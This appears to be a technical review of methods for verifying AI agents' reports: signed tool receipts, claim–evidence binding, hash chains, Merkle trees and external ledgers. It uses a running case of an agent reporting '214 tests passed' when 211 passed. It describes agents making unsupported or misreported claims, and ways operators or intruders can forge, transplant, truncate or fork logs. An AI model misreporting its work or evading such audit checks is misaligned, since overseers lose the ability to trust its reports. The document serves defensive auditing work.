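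Models do not always supply the labels. According to Basu, Claude supplied them in about 92% of cases, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%, and NABAOS treats an unlabelled answer as ungrounded. A model could also deliberately mislabel an inference as direct output. Even without labels, the program can detect when an answer cites a receipt that does not exist or gives a number that differs from the receipt.

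As printed, the HMAC covers five values:

HMAC(K, id | tool name | input digest | output digest | time)

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the code, but the formula includes neither the result count nor the extracted facts. Anyone who can edit a stored receipt could therefore change its count from 211 to 214 without the key. The verifier can detect this change only if somebody kept the raw output, because the count can't be recovered from the digest alone. With the output, the verifier can hash it, compare the result with the authenticated digest, and extract the count again.

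Because the run identifier is also missing, the session ledger has to be complete and closed to the agent, and an auditor needs an authentic copy of it. Both dependencies would go away if the authentication code covered the run identifier and the count.

A developer who makes this change should not just append the new values. If the vertical bars in the formula join strings without separators, the run "run-1" with the tool "2test" gives the same bytes as the run "run-12" with the tool "test". The printed formula avoids this problem because the tool's name is the only value whose length varies much. Farley warns about the same ambiguity in digests of several files. Signing the canonical form of a structured record prevents it.

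To test NABAOS, Basu built NyayaVerifyBench, a set of 1,800 invented agent responses with simulated tool outputs in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 are correct and 1,200 contain an inserted error, 200 for each of six error types. The table compares NABAOS with the best of the other methods, a trained classifier that looks for signs of error in the response.

| Inserted error | Detected by NABAOS | Detected by the classifier |
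|---|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as direct output | 82.3% | 72% |
| Claim that nothing was found, although the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

Basu reports that NABAOS detected 91% of the errors overall, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and added 12 milliseconds per response, a delay short enough for conversation.

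The detection rates are harder to interpret. All six types have 200 cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six, which is 87.2%, not the reported 91%. None of the six percentages gives a whole number of cases out of 200 (94.2% would be 188.4 cases), and Basu does not mention repeated trials that could explain this. It is also unclear why NABAOS missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, since the benchmark creates them by inserting an identifier that does not exist, and a simple lookup should find every one.

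NyayaVerifyBench also contains no transplants (genuine receipts from another session), so the 94.2% does not measure how often NABAOS would notice run A's test receipt in run B. Basu also acknowledges that errors inserted by a researcher may be easier or harder to find than those that models make. NABAOS has separate checks that don't use receipts for web agents whose internal calls the runtime cannot observe.

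### Shared keys and public keys

An HMAC suits NABAOS as long as the runtime and the verification program belong to the same operator, but a customer or an auditor needs receipts with a digital signature. Epistemic Guard and Acta both use Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures.

The agent must not have access to the private key, so Maxwell's proxy runs as a separate process and removes the key from the settings that tool servers inherit when they start. In 40 test calls, no key reached a server this way. If the key is in a file, the proxy also needs its own user account or container. An HMAC key needs the same protection, and it can also leak from any verifier that holds a copy.

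Maxwell states that the protection is complete only if the agent has no route around the proxy, such as direct access to a shell. This condition is hard to meet for coding agents, whose programs usually include a built-in shell. If run B's agent runs its tests in that shell, the proxy has no receipt for them, so the developer has to put the shell behind the proxy too.

The session identifier is optional in Maxwell's receipts, but each receipt goes into a log, and another signature on the log entry covers the session identifier and the entry's position. A complete log entry is therefore linked to its run, but a receipt taken out of the log may not be. In the proxy's tests, the verifier rejected all 200 altered receipts and all four attempts to replay a receipt in another session, reorder entries or use invalid numbers. Four attempts are few, but the check is deterministic, so repeating them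 would add little, and trying more kinds of attack would be more informative.

Maxwell also tested how well receipts help to check an agent's prose. A small classifier looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and ordinary code then searches for a receipt of a successful call with a matching action and target. Among 60 responses from two open-weight models with access to tools, this method caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but raised a false alarm on 13 of the 34 supported responses. Without the receipts, the classifier caught the same number but raised 24 false alarms. Most of the 13 false alarms with receipts came from sentences such as "attempted X, but failed", which the program mistook for claims of success, and the rest came from tool names it did not recognize. Accuracy was 76.7% on these 60 responses and 93.2% on a different set of 250, but 100 of the 250 came from conversations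 without tools, where there were no receipts to match.

Farley's Acta receipts are narrower in scope. They record whether a policy allowed an action, not whether the action took place. If run B's agent asks to deploy and the policy allows it, the receipt contains the decision "allow" even if the deployment never starts. Farley forbids verifiers from treating such a receipt as evidence of execution and requires a separate receipt after the call for that purpose. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026), another individual draft, focuses on whether a system performed an action and what the outcome was.

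| Format | Authentication | Run or session identifier authenticated | Order authenticated | Result authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABAOS, by Basu | HMAC | No | No | Digest of the output, but not the result count |
| Epistemic Guard, by Maxwell | Ed25519 | Optional in the receipt, included in the log entry | Yes, in the log entry | Digest of the output and whether the call succeeded |
| Acta, by Farley | Ed25519, with alternatives | Optional | Optional, through the digest of the preceding receipt | The policy's decision, with an optional digest of the output |
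| XAIP, by xkumakichi | Ed25519 | No | No | Digest of the output and whether the call succeeded |

A verifier must also know that the public key belongs to the runtime. If it takes the key from the receipt, a forger can generate a key pair, sign a fake receipt and include the matching public key. Farley calls such a signature worse than none because it looks like protection. The verifier should get the key separately, for example from its own configuration or a web address it can authenticate.

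### Who can sign a false receipt

All these formats rely on the honesty of the party that controls the runtime and its key. Suppose run B's tests ended with 211 passes and 3 failures. The operator can sign a payload that reports 214 passes, with the correct run identifier and the digest of a matching invented output. The signature is valid, the identifier matches and the time is plausible. Call numbers do not prevent this, because the operator can write the whole series. The RFC Editor's architecture therefore assumes that the component that signs evidence is isolated from the component it reports on, and warns that anyone who compromises the signing key can forge evidence.

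With Ed25519, a customer who later proves that three tests failed can still use the receipt to show that the holder of the operator's key signed a false result, which an HMAC would not allow. xkumakichi's format also lets the party that delegated the task sign the receipt. This second signature shows that both parties approved the same record, but not that both observed the test, and they could be colluding.

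A thief with a copy of the key can do the same as the operator. According to Farley, every receipt signed with a compromised key becomes suspect, and issuers should replace keys regularly and publish the period for which each is valid. But a thief can backdate a forged receipt to before the theft. Only a record outside the issuer's control can show that a genuine receipt existed before the theft. Farley mentions a trial in which a public log recorded when each receipt arrived.

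An honest runtime can also sign a false result, because it records what a tool returned. If a deployment service wrongly reports success, Maxwell's proxy produces a valid receipt for that answer. A receipt signed by the service would not correct this error, but it would keep the runtime's operator from inventing an answer without the service's involvement. Protected hardware can prevent the operator from accessing the runtime's signing key.

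## Binding a claim, its evidence and its run together

A signed receipt records what a tool call returned, but the user reads the agent's separate report. An auditor still has to establish that a sentence in the report came from run B and is based on a particular receipt. Transplants remain possible even if the agent cites a source for each claim and the log is kept.

Suppose run B's tests ended with 211 passes and 3 failures. An auditor receives the claim "214 tests passed", a citation to a line in run A's test output, and run B's log. A program that checks citations finds the line, which reads "214 passed". A program that checks logs finds run B's events unaltered and in order. Both checks pass because neither compares the citation with the log. A similar problem in software updates is called a mix-and-match attack. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, is meant to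 stop attackers from making a client use a combination of metadata that never existed together in the repository.

A citation from the right run is still useless if nobody recorded what it refers to. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The agents noted which inputs they based each action on, using labels such as `in-3`. Each label has meaning only within one run, and a table maps it to a record. In one case, the agent read a bill, transferred money to the account on it and gave `in-3` as its basis. The researchers gave two language models the tool log and the agent's note, and asked which record the agent had cited.

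Answering 28 of the 64 cases required the table. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of those 28 cases, and 22 of the answers were correct guesses. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a definite answer in 21, and 12 were correct. With the table, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 cases and Luna in 21. A simple lookup program answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, in all 64 cases both with and without the table. Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so the study does not show how often real logs lack them. It does show that a language model's correct guesses can hide a missing table, because a test that counts only correct answers would have credited them.

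Kainan and Hershman's signed evidence names the outcome it is for, such as a commit, and cites each log by its digest. If one log supports several outcomes, the runtime must produce separate evidence for each. But a report can make several claims about one outcome, and each claim then needs its own link to the evidence.

### What an EC-Agent receipt contains

Hu and colleagues built EC-Agent to link each claim to its evidence and its run. They designed it for agents that answer questions from documents, but a test program's stored output can take the place of a document.

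Suppose run B made 15 tool calls and its log has two events for each, a request and a result. These are events 0 to 29, and the final answer, "214 tests passed, deployed to staging", is event 30. For the claim c = "214 tests passed", the receipt combines the following parts:

- The anchor, ρ_c = (j, f, u, v, h_c), locates the claim in the recorded answer. Here j is the event's number, f is the name of the text field, u and v are the positions where the claim starts and ends, and h_c is the SHA-256 digest of the claim. In run B, j = 30, u = 0 and v = 16.
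- The evidence list, R_c, gives the source document, the passage, its position, its digest and an exact quotation. In run B, it should point to a line in the output of call 12.
- The execution digest, D_exec, covers all events up to and including the answer, in order.
- The manifest, m, identifies the run and its sources. The source version and access state, ν, record which version the agent saw and whether it was allowed to read it.

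The execution digest is

D_exec = SHA256(UTF8(δ) ‖ UTF8(J(E))),

where E is the ordered list of events, J writes data in canonical form, UTF8 turns text into bytes and ‖ joins byte strings. The fixed label δ ensures that a digest made for another purpose cannot serve as an execution digest. The joint digest is

D_joint(c) = SHA256(UTF8("ecagent.receipt\0") ‖ D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ UTF8(J(ρ_c)) ‖ H_R ‖ H_m),

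where H_R is the digest of the evidence list and H_m is a digest of the required manifest fields. The text in quotation marks is another fixed label, and \0 is a zero byte that ends it. Only the anchor varies in length, so joining the values creates no ambiguity.

The formula has no separate term for ν. The source version and access state are in the manifest, so H_m covers them only if the developer includes those fields in the digest. For run B, the manifest fields must include the run's identifier and commit c2.

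The verifier extracts characters 0 to 15 from event 30, since the end position, 16, is exclusive. It compares them with the claim, rereads the cited passage, and recomputes both digests. The other claim in the answer, "deployed to staging", has the same D_exec but needs its own anchor, evidence and joint digest. A program must therefore split the answer into claims first, and any claim it misses gets no receipt.

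The anchor shows only that the words appear in the answer. If the answer had been "I could not confirm that 214 tests passed", an anchor for its last 16 characters would still be valid. The program that extracts claims should therefore keep whole sentences or check the words around a claim.

### Moving "214 tests passed" from run A to run B

Suppose run A made 12 calls, so its answer is event 24. This answer also begins with "214 tests passed". Someone then presents run A's receipt as evidence for run B. The table compares the inputs to the joint digest.

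| Input | In run A's receipt | In a receipt for run B | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | `ecagent.receipt` | `ecagent.receipt` | No |
| h_c | Digest of "214 tests passed" | Digest of "214 tests passed" | No |
| ρ_c | Event 24, positions 0 to 16 | Event 30, positions 0 to 16 | Yes |
| H_R | Digest of a reference to run A's test output | Digest of a reference to run B's test output | Yes |
| D_exec | Digest of run A's events | Digest of run B's events | Yes |
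| H_m | Run A, commit c1 | Run B, commit c2 | Yes |

Both agents wrote the same words, so the claim's digest is the same. If the forger leaves the receipt unchanged, the D_exec that the verifier computes from run B's log differs from the one in the receipt. If the forger replaces the receipt's value with run B's D_exec, the joint digest no longer matches.

The forger can also recompute the joint digest, because SHA-256 needs no key, and can easily correct the anchor, because run B's agent did write "214 tests passed". The evidence is harder to fake because run B's stored output contains "211 passed". The forger must also alter that output or add run A's output to run B's sources. Someone who can rewrite the log, the sources, the manifest and the receipt can make them all consistent.

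Hu and colleagues therefore assume that the program running the agent, the event recorder, the manifest and the verifier are trustworthy, and that the attacker edits stored files only after the run. Where this assumption is too strong, they suggest a signed log, an authenticated source of events or hardware attestation. In run B, the runtime could sign D_joint with the key it uses for its receipts. This would stop a forger who lacks the key, but not a dishonest recorder.

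### Results for 1,280 substitutions

Starting from valid receipts, Hu and colleagues made ten kinds of substitution, with 128 trials each. The full set of checks, which they call the joint contract, detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions (99.6%). They also tested simpler methods:

| Method | Transplanted claim | Transplanted evidence | Receipt from another run | Wrong source version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
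| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
| Log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Citation and separate log | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Citation and log with a shared run ID | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Joint contract | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

The shared run ID helps greatly in detecting receipts from another run, but it hardly helps in detecting transplanted claims. Suppose run B's answer contains "deployment pending", and somebody attaches the claim "deployment succeeded" to run B's genuine log. The run ID is correct, but that claim never appeared in run B's answer, and without an anchor the verifier doesn't know where in the answer to check.

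The joint contract's high score is expected, because the attacks target links it was designed to check. The simpler methods' scores are more useful to a developer. Adding a run ID to every record is an easy first step, but most transplanted claims would still pass that check.

The five missed substitutions are odd for a deterministic check, and Hu and colleagues do not explain them. The check missed one displaced anchor, one transplanted execution, and one exchange of receipts each between actions, between runs and between agent settings. The displaced anchor is especially hard to explain because moving an anchor changes ρ_c and therefore D_joint. The check should have caught all 128 unless the test also replaced the stored joint digest. Exchanging receipts between two runs with identical events and manifest fields would leave nothing to detect, but the paper does not say whether any trial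 did this. An error in the software or in the construction of the trials is also possible.

The check also rejected 0.31% of valid receipts, which the paper does not explain either. The paper's list of released artefacts includes one two-event example that readers can replay, but not the 1,280 trials, so an outsider cannot look up the five misses. The 99.6% is best read as a result for one implementation, not as evidence that an attacker has a 0.4% chance against the formula.

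In another experiment, Hu and colleagues removed one property at a time and repeated the attack that it was meant to stop.

| Property | What the verifier checks | Attack detected with all seven properties | Attack detected without this property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim emission | The anchor leads to the exact claim | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| Source | The cited passage, quotation and digest match | 100% | 3.9% |
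| Ordered execution | The events are the recorded ones, in the recorded order | 100% | 2.3% |
| Oracle separation | The agent had no access to the benchmark's correct answers | 100% | 1.6% |
| Bundle replay | The saved files still pass when a new process checks them | 99.2% | 4.7% |
| Rerun consistency | A new execution produces the same events | 98.4% | 6.3% |
| Version and access | The agent saw this source version and was allowed to | 100% | 2.3% |

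The detection rates for the other attacks stayed the same, so the remaining checks did not make up for the missing one. Oracle separation matters mainly in benchmarks, where an agent could otherwise copy the expected answer. Version binding also worked in a separate test with changing documents, where EC-Agent's strictest setting rejected 189 of 190 passages from outdated versions.

### The costs of replay and rerun

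Bundle replay is much faster than a rerun. In a replay, a new process loads the saved log, sources, manifest and receipt and repeats the checks without starting the agent. Hu and colleagues measured an average of 1.31 milliseconds for this. A rerun starts the agent again under the same conditions and compares the new events with the old ones. It took 16.88 seconds, almost 13,000 times as long.

The other overhead is small. Preparing the data took 0.19 milliseconds per execution, and checking the receipt during the run took 0.47 milliseconds. A receipt took up 1,876 bytes, compared with 11,243 bytes for the log, and Hu and colleagues report 16.9% additional storage. Recording receipts did not change the agent's success rate, and its events were identical with and without them in 99.86% of matched pairs.

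Of the 7,650 executions in each setting that produced receipts, only 8 to 15 failed when rerun, and 2 or 3 failed when replayed. However, the researchers had fixed the model, prompt, tools, documents and random seeds. A company that uses a hosted model usually can't control all of these, so a rerun that takes a different path does not show that the original log was false. Rerunning run B would also deploy to staging again unless the runtime used an isolated copy. Replay is more practical for everyday audits and, unlike a rerun, it checks the saved evidence itself.

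### Valid receipts for unsupported claims

A receipt can pass every one of these checks even though the cited passage does not support the claim, so EC-Agent judges support separately. Its simplest rule for this compares words. Let T(x) be the set of distinct words in a text x, ignoring capital letters and words of one character. The rule accepts a claim c on the basis of a passage s if s contains c, or if

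|T(c) ∩ T(s)| / |T(c)| ≥ 0.5.

Suppose the claim is "214 tests passed" and the passage is "211 tests passed, 3 failed". Two of the claim's three words, "tests" and "passed", occur in the passage. The ratio is 2/3, so the rule accepts the claim even though the passage contradicts it.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with 16 valid receipts. They made nine kinds of structural change to each, such as altering a quotation, moving a passage's position or reordering events, and the verifier rejected all 144 altered receipts. They also wrote 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources, and the rule accepted all 16. Because they wrote these claims to satisfy the rule, the test doesn't measure how often the weakness matters.

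A larger test of 384 pairs gives a better estimate. For each pair, two people independently judged whether the cited passage supported the claim, without knowing EC-Agent's decision, and a third resolved disagreements. The published rates correspond to 192 supported and 192 unsupported claims.

| Method | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
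| Valid receipt alone | 99.0% | 93.8% | 0.04 ms |
| Word overlap | 88.5% | 32.3% | 0.06 ms |
| Word overlap with a conflict guard | 85.4% | 7.3% | 0.23 ms |
| Model trained to detect whether one text implies another | 87.0% | 14.6% | 6.84 ms |
| Language model as judge | 88.5% | 12.0% | 730 ms |

A valid receipt is almost useless for telling whether a claim is supported, because nearly all the unsupported claims had one too. It also doesn't make the evidence sufficient by Zhu and Chang's test.

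The conflict guard is deterministic. It requires every number, name and time in the claim to appear in the passage, and it rejects pairs of opposites such as "opened" and "closed". It would reject "214 tests passed" on the evidence "211 tests passed, 3 failed", because 214 does not appear in the evidence. But its published list of 23 pairs of conflicting words, 15 of them colours, does not include "passed" and "failed". By the published rules, the guard would accept "214 tests passed" on the evidence "214 tests failed".

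A developer could add this pair, but agents can phrase a result in many other ways. The guard accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims on types of wording that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its development, compared with 12.5% for the language model.

### Claims written as data

The runtime can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the agent to state important claims as structured data. Run B's agent could add a record with the type "tests passed", the value 214 and the source "receipt 12". A program could then compare the value with the receipt's signed `passed` field. The runtime could also generate the prose sentence from the record, so that the two match.

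Maxwell's program for checking prose similarly lets the agent declare each completed action in a tag with a verb and a target. The program compares the complete names of targets, such as files, so a receipt for dep-31 does not support a claim about dep-318.

A claimed value can match its evidence and still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. Xiaofei Zhang's *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) describes such a failure in TGMS, a database system for agents. A query had 343 results, but the system returned only the first 100 and marked the list as truncated. Despite the mark, the model counted the returned rows and reported 100 reachable accounts, which was wrong for the full database. A test log that the runtime has shortened could mislead an agent in the same way.

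TGMS now attaches the mark to everything computed from an incomplete result and rejects claims that treat such a result as complete. It caught all 15 truncated counts that Zhang constructed for a test, but none when he switched this mechanism off. In the main experiment, 21 of 220 answers contained an unsupported claim when TGMS recorded its verdicts without acting on them. When it removed unsupported claims, none of the remaining 199 answers contained one.

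The zero follows from the design, because the same program removes the claims and counts those that remain. Accuracy is a stricter test, and Zhang reports that only 54.8% of the 199 answers were correct. If an agent queries the wrong thing and reports the result faithfully, neither a binding nor a check for support will detect the mistake.

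## Logs that reveal altered and missing entries

The execution digest in an EC-Agent receipt covers all of a run's events, so the runtime can compute it only after the final answer. Until then, somebody could change the stored events unnoticed. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The runtime computes a new digest after every event, and each digest also covers all earlier events.

### A hash chain over four events

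Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the classic hash chain as

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i),

where X_i is event number i, H is a hash function and ‖ joins byte strings. The latest value is the head of the chain. If run B's chain starts from the digest of its manifest, every value in it also depends on run B's identifier.

Suppose run B's agent deployed first and tested afterwards, and the log contains the four events below. To keep the arithmetic short, each event is a small number x, the manifest's digest is 5, and (10 × previous value + x) mod 97 replaces H. This formula would be useless in practice because anyone can find a different event that gives the same result.

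| Event | x | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the run opens on commit c2 | 12 | (50 + 12) mod 97 = 62 |
| 1: deployment dep-318 starts | 31 | (620 + 31) mod 97 = 69 |
| 2: the tests end with 211 passes and 3 failures | 11 | (690 + 11) mod 97 = 22 |
| 3: dep-318 ends in an error | 45 | (220 + 45) mod 97 = 71 |

A verifier who knows the head is 71 can recompute the chain from the events. The next table shows the results after three kinds of tampering.

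| Tampering | What the forger gains | Recomputed values |
|---|---|---|
| Change event 2 to 214 passes (x = 14) | The tests seem to have succeeded | 62, 69, 25, 4 |
| Delete event 2 | The failed tests disappear | 62, 69, 56 |
| Swap events 1 and 2 | The agent seems to have tested before it deployed | 62, 49, 36, 17 |

None of these chains ends in 71. Like any digest, the head must not be stored only with the log, so the runtime has to authenticate the values with a key or give the head to somebody else.

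*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a log in which each entry had an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, over its sequence number, its content and the previous entry's HMAC. The researchers changed a field, removed a middle entry, swapped two entries, replaced an HMAC with random characters, and forged the first entry's HMAC while updating the second entry to match. They made each change 100 times on logs of ten entries, and the verifier detected all 500 changes. The test did not include removing entries from the end of the log, which chaining does not detect.

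### A missing end

If somebody deletes event 3, the remaining values 62, 69 and 22 are all correct. The log then shows that dep-318 started but not that it failed. Anyone who already holds event 3 or the head 71 can detect the deletion, but a verifier who receives only the shortened file cannot.

To make a shortened log detectable, the runtime adds a signed closing record when run B ends. This record states that the run has closed and that four events precede it. A shortened log then either lacks the closing record or has the wrong number of events. The closing record may also be missing because the runtime crashed, so the verifier should treat a log without one as inconclusive until more evidence is available.

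In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey describe a log that ends with a timestamped closing record. After writing this record, the logging machine erases its current key, so an intruder who breaks in later can't shorten the log and add a new closing record. The logging machine also registers each new log with a trusted machine that is due to receive it eventually, so that deletion of the entire log can be detected.

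### A rewrite by an intruder with the key

If the runtime uses one key for the whole run, an intruder who steals it can rewrite every earlier entry. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by changing the key after each entry. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, their scheme works as follows:

1. The logging machine and the trusted machine share a secret starting key, A₀.
2. For entry j, the logging machine computes the chain value Y_j and authenticates it with the current key: Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), where MAC is a message authentication code such as HMAC.
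3. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j), and irretrievably erases A_j.

An intruder who takes over the runtime after event 2 finds the key A₃. To change the test result in event 2, they would need A₂, which they could compute from A₃ only by reversing the hash function. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute A₂ by repeated hashing and check the entry.

If the intruder breaks in before the machine has erased A₂, they can alter event 2 as well, and from then on they can write whatever they like into the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Prevention requires hardware that cannot overwrite its records, such as a write-once disk or a printer.

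For agent runs, evolving keys are useful against someone who breaks into an honest runtime. They do not stop an operator who kept a copy of A₀ from forging entries, because that operator can recompute every key and entry. The trusted machine also has A₀ and could do the same. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended the approach with public-key cryptography, which lets someone check a log without being able to write one.

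Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging machines periodically record their chain values in each other's logs. If another company's runtime has recorded the value 71 for run B, the operator of run B can no longer replace the events without contradicting that company's log.

### Two versions for two readers

An operator who controls the signing key can also keep two logs, which is called forking the log. The auditor receives the true events with the signed head 71, and the customer receives the edited ones with the signed head 4. Each log passes every check by itself, so the auditor and the customer can detect the fork only by comparing what they received.

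Crosby and Wallach's design treats the logger as entirely untrusted. After each event, the logger must sign and release a commitment, a value that fixes the whole log up to that point, as the head of a chain does. Whoever submitted the event passes the commitment to auditors, who compare the commitments they receive. Two signed commitments with different values for the same position prove that the logger cheated. The logger can also publish each commitment where everyone sees the same one.

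*Agent Flight Recorder*, a system by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*

, their paper of the same name, publishes its commitments on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The recorder groups an agent's actions into epochs of, for example, 100 events. For each epoch t it computes a digest M_t of the events and then

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

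so the epochs themselves form a chain. Only the 32-byte value R_t and a pointer to the previous one go onto the blockchain. If the operator deletes an entire epoch, the next pointer no longer matches.

Publishing 100,000 events in epochs of 100 cost $2.30. The full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In tests with artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. The most recent events remain exposed until the recorder publishes their epoch. The blockchain does not store the events, so someone must store them separately.

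Few companies will need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves recommend a hash chain on write-once storage for internal audits. They also say that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the operator and the customer can agree on a third party. *NovaFabric* takes this approach, with a trusted timestamp and a separate log for each customer.

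The operator of a public log can show different versions of it to different readers. Certificate Transparency, the best-known design of this kind, records the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling state in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a dishonest operator could evade the design's auditing this way, and they leave the exchange of commitments between readers to other work. Until readers compare commitments, they have to trust the operator to show everyone the same log.

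### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is slow to check when a log is long, because the verifier needs every later event to confirm that event 2 belongs to a chain with a known head. A Merkle tree hashes events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest remains, called the root. The verifier then needs only a few digests to confirm that an event belongs to the tree with that root.

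For run B's four events, let a, b, c and d be the digests of events 0 to 3. The tree is then

g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), root = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h).

For an event, the hash input starts with a 0 instead, for example c = H(0 ‖ X₂). Without these prefixes, a forger could present the joined digests a ‖ b as a single event, because its digest would also be g.

An inclusion proof shows that an event is in the tree. The proof for event 2 consists of d and g. The verifier hashes the event to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the published root. If somebody has changed 211 to 214 in the event, the result won't match the root.

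A consistency proof shows that a newer log only added events to an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(1 ‖ g ‖ c), when run B had three events. The proof for the four-event log consists of c, d and g. The auditor recomputes the old root from g and c, and the new root from all three. If both match, the first three events are the same in both logs. An operator who has forked the log cannot produce such a proof between the two versions.

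A tree with 1,024 events has ten levels of pairs, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The sizes below assume 32-byte digests.

| Proof for 1,024 events | Number of digests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in a Merkle tree | 10 | 320 bytes |
| Consistency between two trees, at most | log₂ 1,024 + 1 = 11 | 352 bytes |
| Inclusion in a hash chain, on average | About 512 | About 16 KB |

In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced inclusion proofs of about 3 KB, while a hash chain would have required an average of 40 million digests. That figure for the chain assumes that it hashes digests of the events, since otherwise the verifier needs the full events. The gap widens as the log grows, because doubling the number of events adds only one digest to an inclusion proof.

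Run B has only 15 tool calls, so an auditor can easily read its whole chain. A tree becomes worthwhile when a company keeps one log for thousands of runs, because it lets the company prove to a customer that run B's closing record is in the log without disclosing other customers' runs.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to prove that a list of search results is complete. The runtime could flag every event that reports a failure and every node above it. In run B, events 2 and 3, h and the root have the flag, but g does not. An auditor who asks for all failures receives events 2 and 3, along with g and its empty flag, which shows that events 0 and 1 contain no flagged failure. The hashes cover the flags, so the operator can't remove one later, but the runtime must set them correctly to begin with. An ordinary search has no such proof of completeness, which is a weakness of some public receipt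 logs.

These proofs are useful only if somebody requests them. An operator who knows that nobody will check a commitment can falsify the events behind it. Auditors don't have to check every commitment. If an operator has falsified the events behind 30 commitments and auditors check a random 10% of all commitments, the chance that they miss all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

### Events that never reached the log

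A chain or tree protects only the events that the runtime put into it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by modifying the runtime of aider, a coding agent, to keep a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made the runtime leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the record after the runtime wrote it.

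Unmodified software can lose events too. SWE-agent, a widely used research system, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across several systems, however, Dai and colleagues found that only 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

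Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing cannot reveal an entry that the runtime left out of the log. Suppose the claim is "run B deployed only to staging", and the log contains only dep-318, a staging deployment. Either dep-318 was the only deployment, or the agent also deployed to production and the runtime didn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. Since the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, the only verdict that is correct in both is "undecidable", or inconclusive.

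The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent recorders are accurate. The first assumption is generous, since aider's false sentences also passed the chain's check. Without it, the log would be even weaker evidence.

Such a claim is easier to refute than to support. A single authentic record of a production deployment would refute "only to staging". Supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any production deployment, kept by someone other than the audited party.

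Comparing two records can also fail to show what happened. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside the logged path, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the account. Unless the gateway also records which program sent each email, the two records can't establish which of these happened.

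Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind, a ledger of the messages between the runtime and the model, kept by the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent ran). A program compared the ledger with the runtime's record, counting events found only in the ledger as omissions and events found only in the runtime's record as inventions. The researchers finalized the program's rules before producing the GPT-5.5 runs. On those runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

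By comparison, the most cautious of three language models that read the records without the ledger detected 49% of alterations in an earlier set of 115 and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A ledger is therefore a much better safeguard than a careful reader, but it has to be outside the control of anyone who might falsify the runtime's record.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions without a second full record. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for investigating agents' actions in which separate recorders observe tool calls, model calls and other channels, and number the entries on each channel. If the tool-call recorder's entries go from 11 to 13, entry 12 is missing. This works only for channels that pass through a recorder, so an agent that reaches the deployment service by another route leaves no gap in the numbers.

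### Runs that nobody shows

Even with a complete log of run B, the customer cannot tell whether the operator ran the same task five times and showed only the best result. To detect this, somebody must have fixed the list of expected runs in advance. Zhu and Chang use ClaimReceipt to do this for experiments, and the same idea applies on a smaller scale to repeated test runs.

Their trial simulated sales between buyer and seller agents in a hotel setting. It combined 15 buyer profiles with two sets of rules, which gave 30 planned transactions. The procedure had five steps:

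1. One key signed a manifest that listed all 30 transactions, the rules for retries and the planned analysis.
2. An outside timestamping service received the manifest's digest and confirmed it at 08:13:20.192.
3. A second key signed a ticket for each transaction, the first of them five milliseconds later.
4. Each transaction ended with a signed final receipt, whether the buyer accepted the offer (24 cases) or not (6 cases). The receipts formed a hash chain.
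5. The verifier compared the receipts with the manifest.

The researchers then withheld the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, so without the manifest the experiment would have looked complete.

| Check | All 30 receipts | 29 receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the planned transactions | Pass | Inconclusive |
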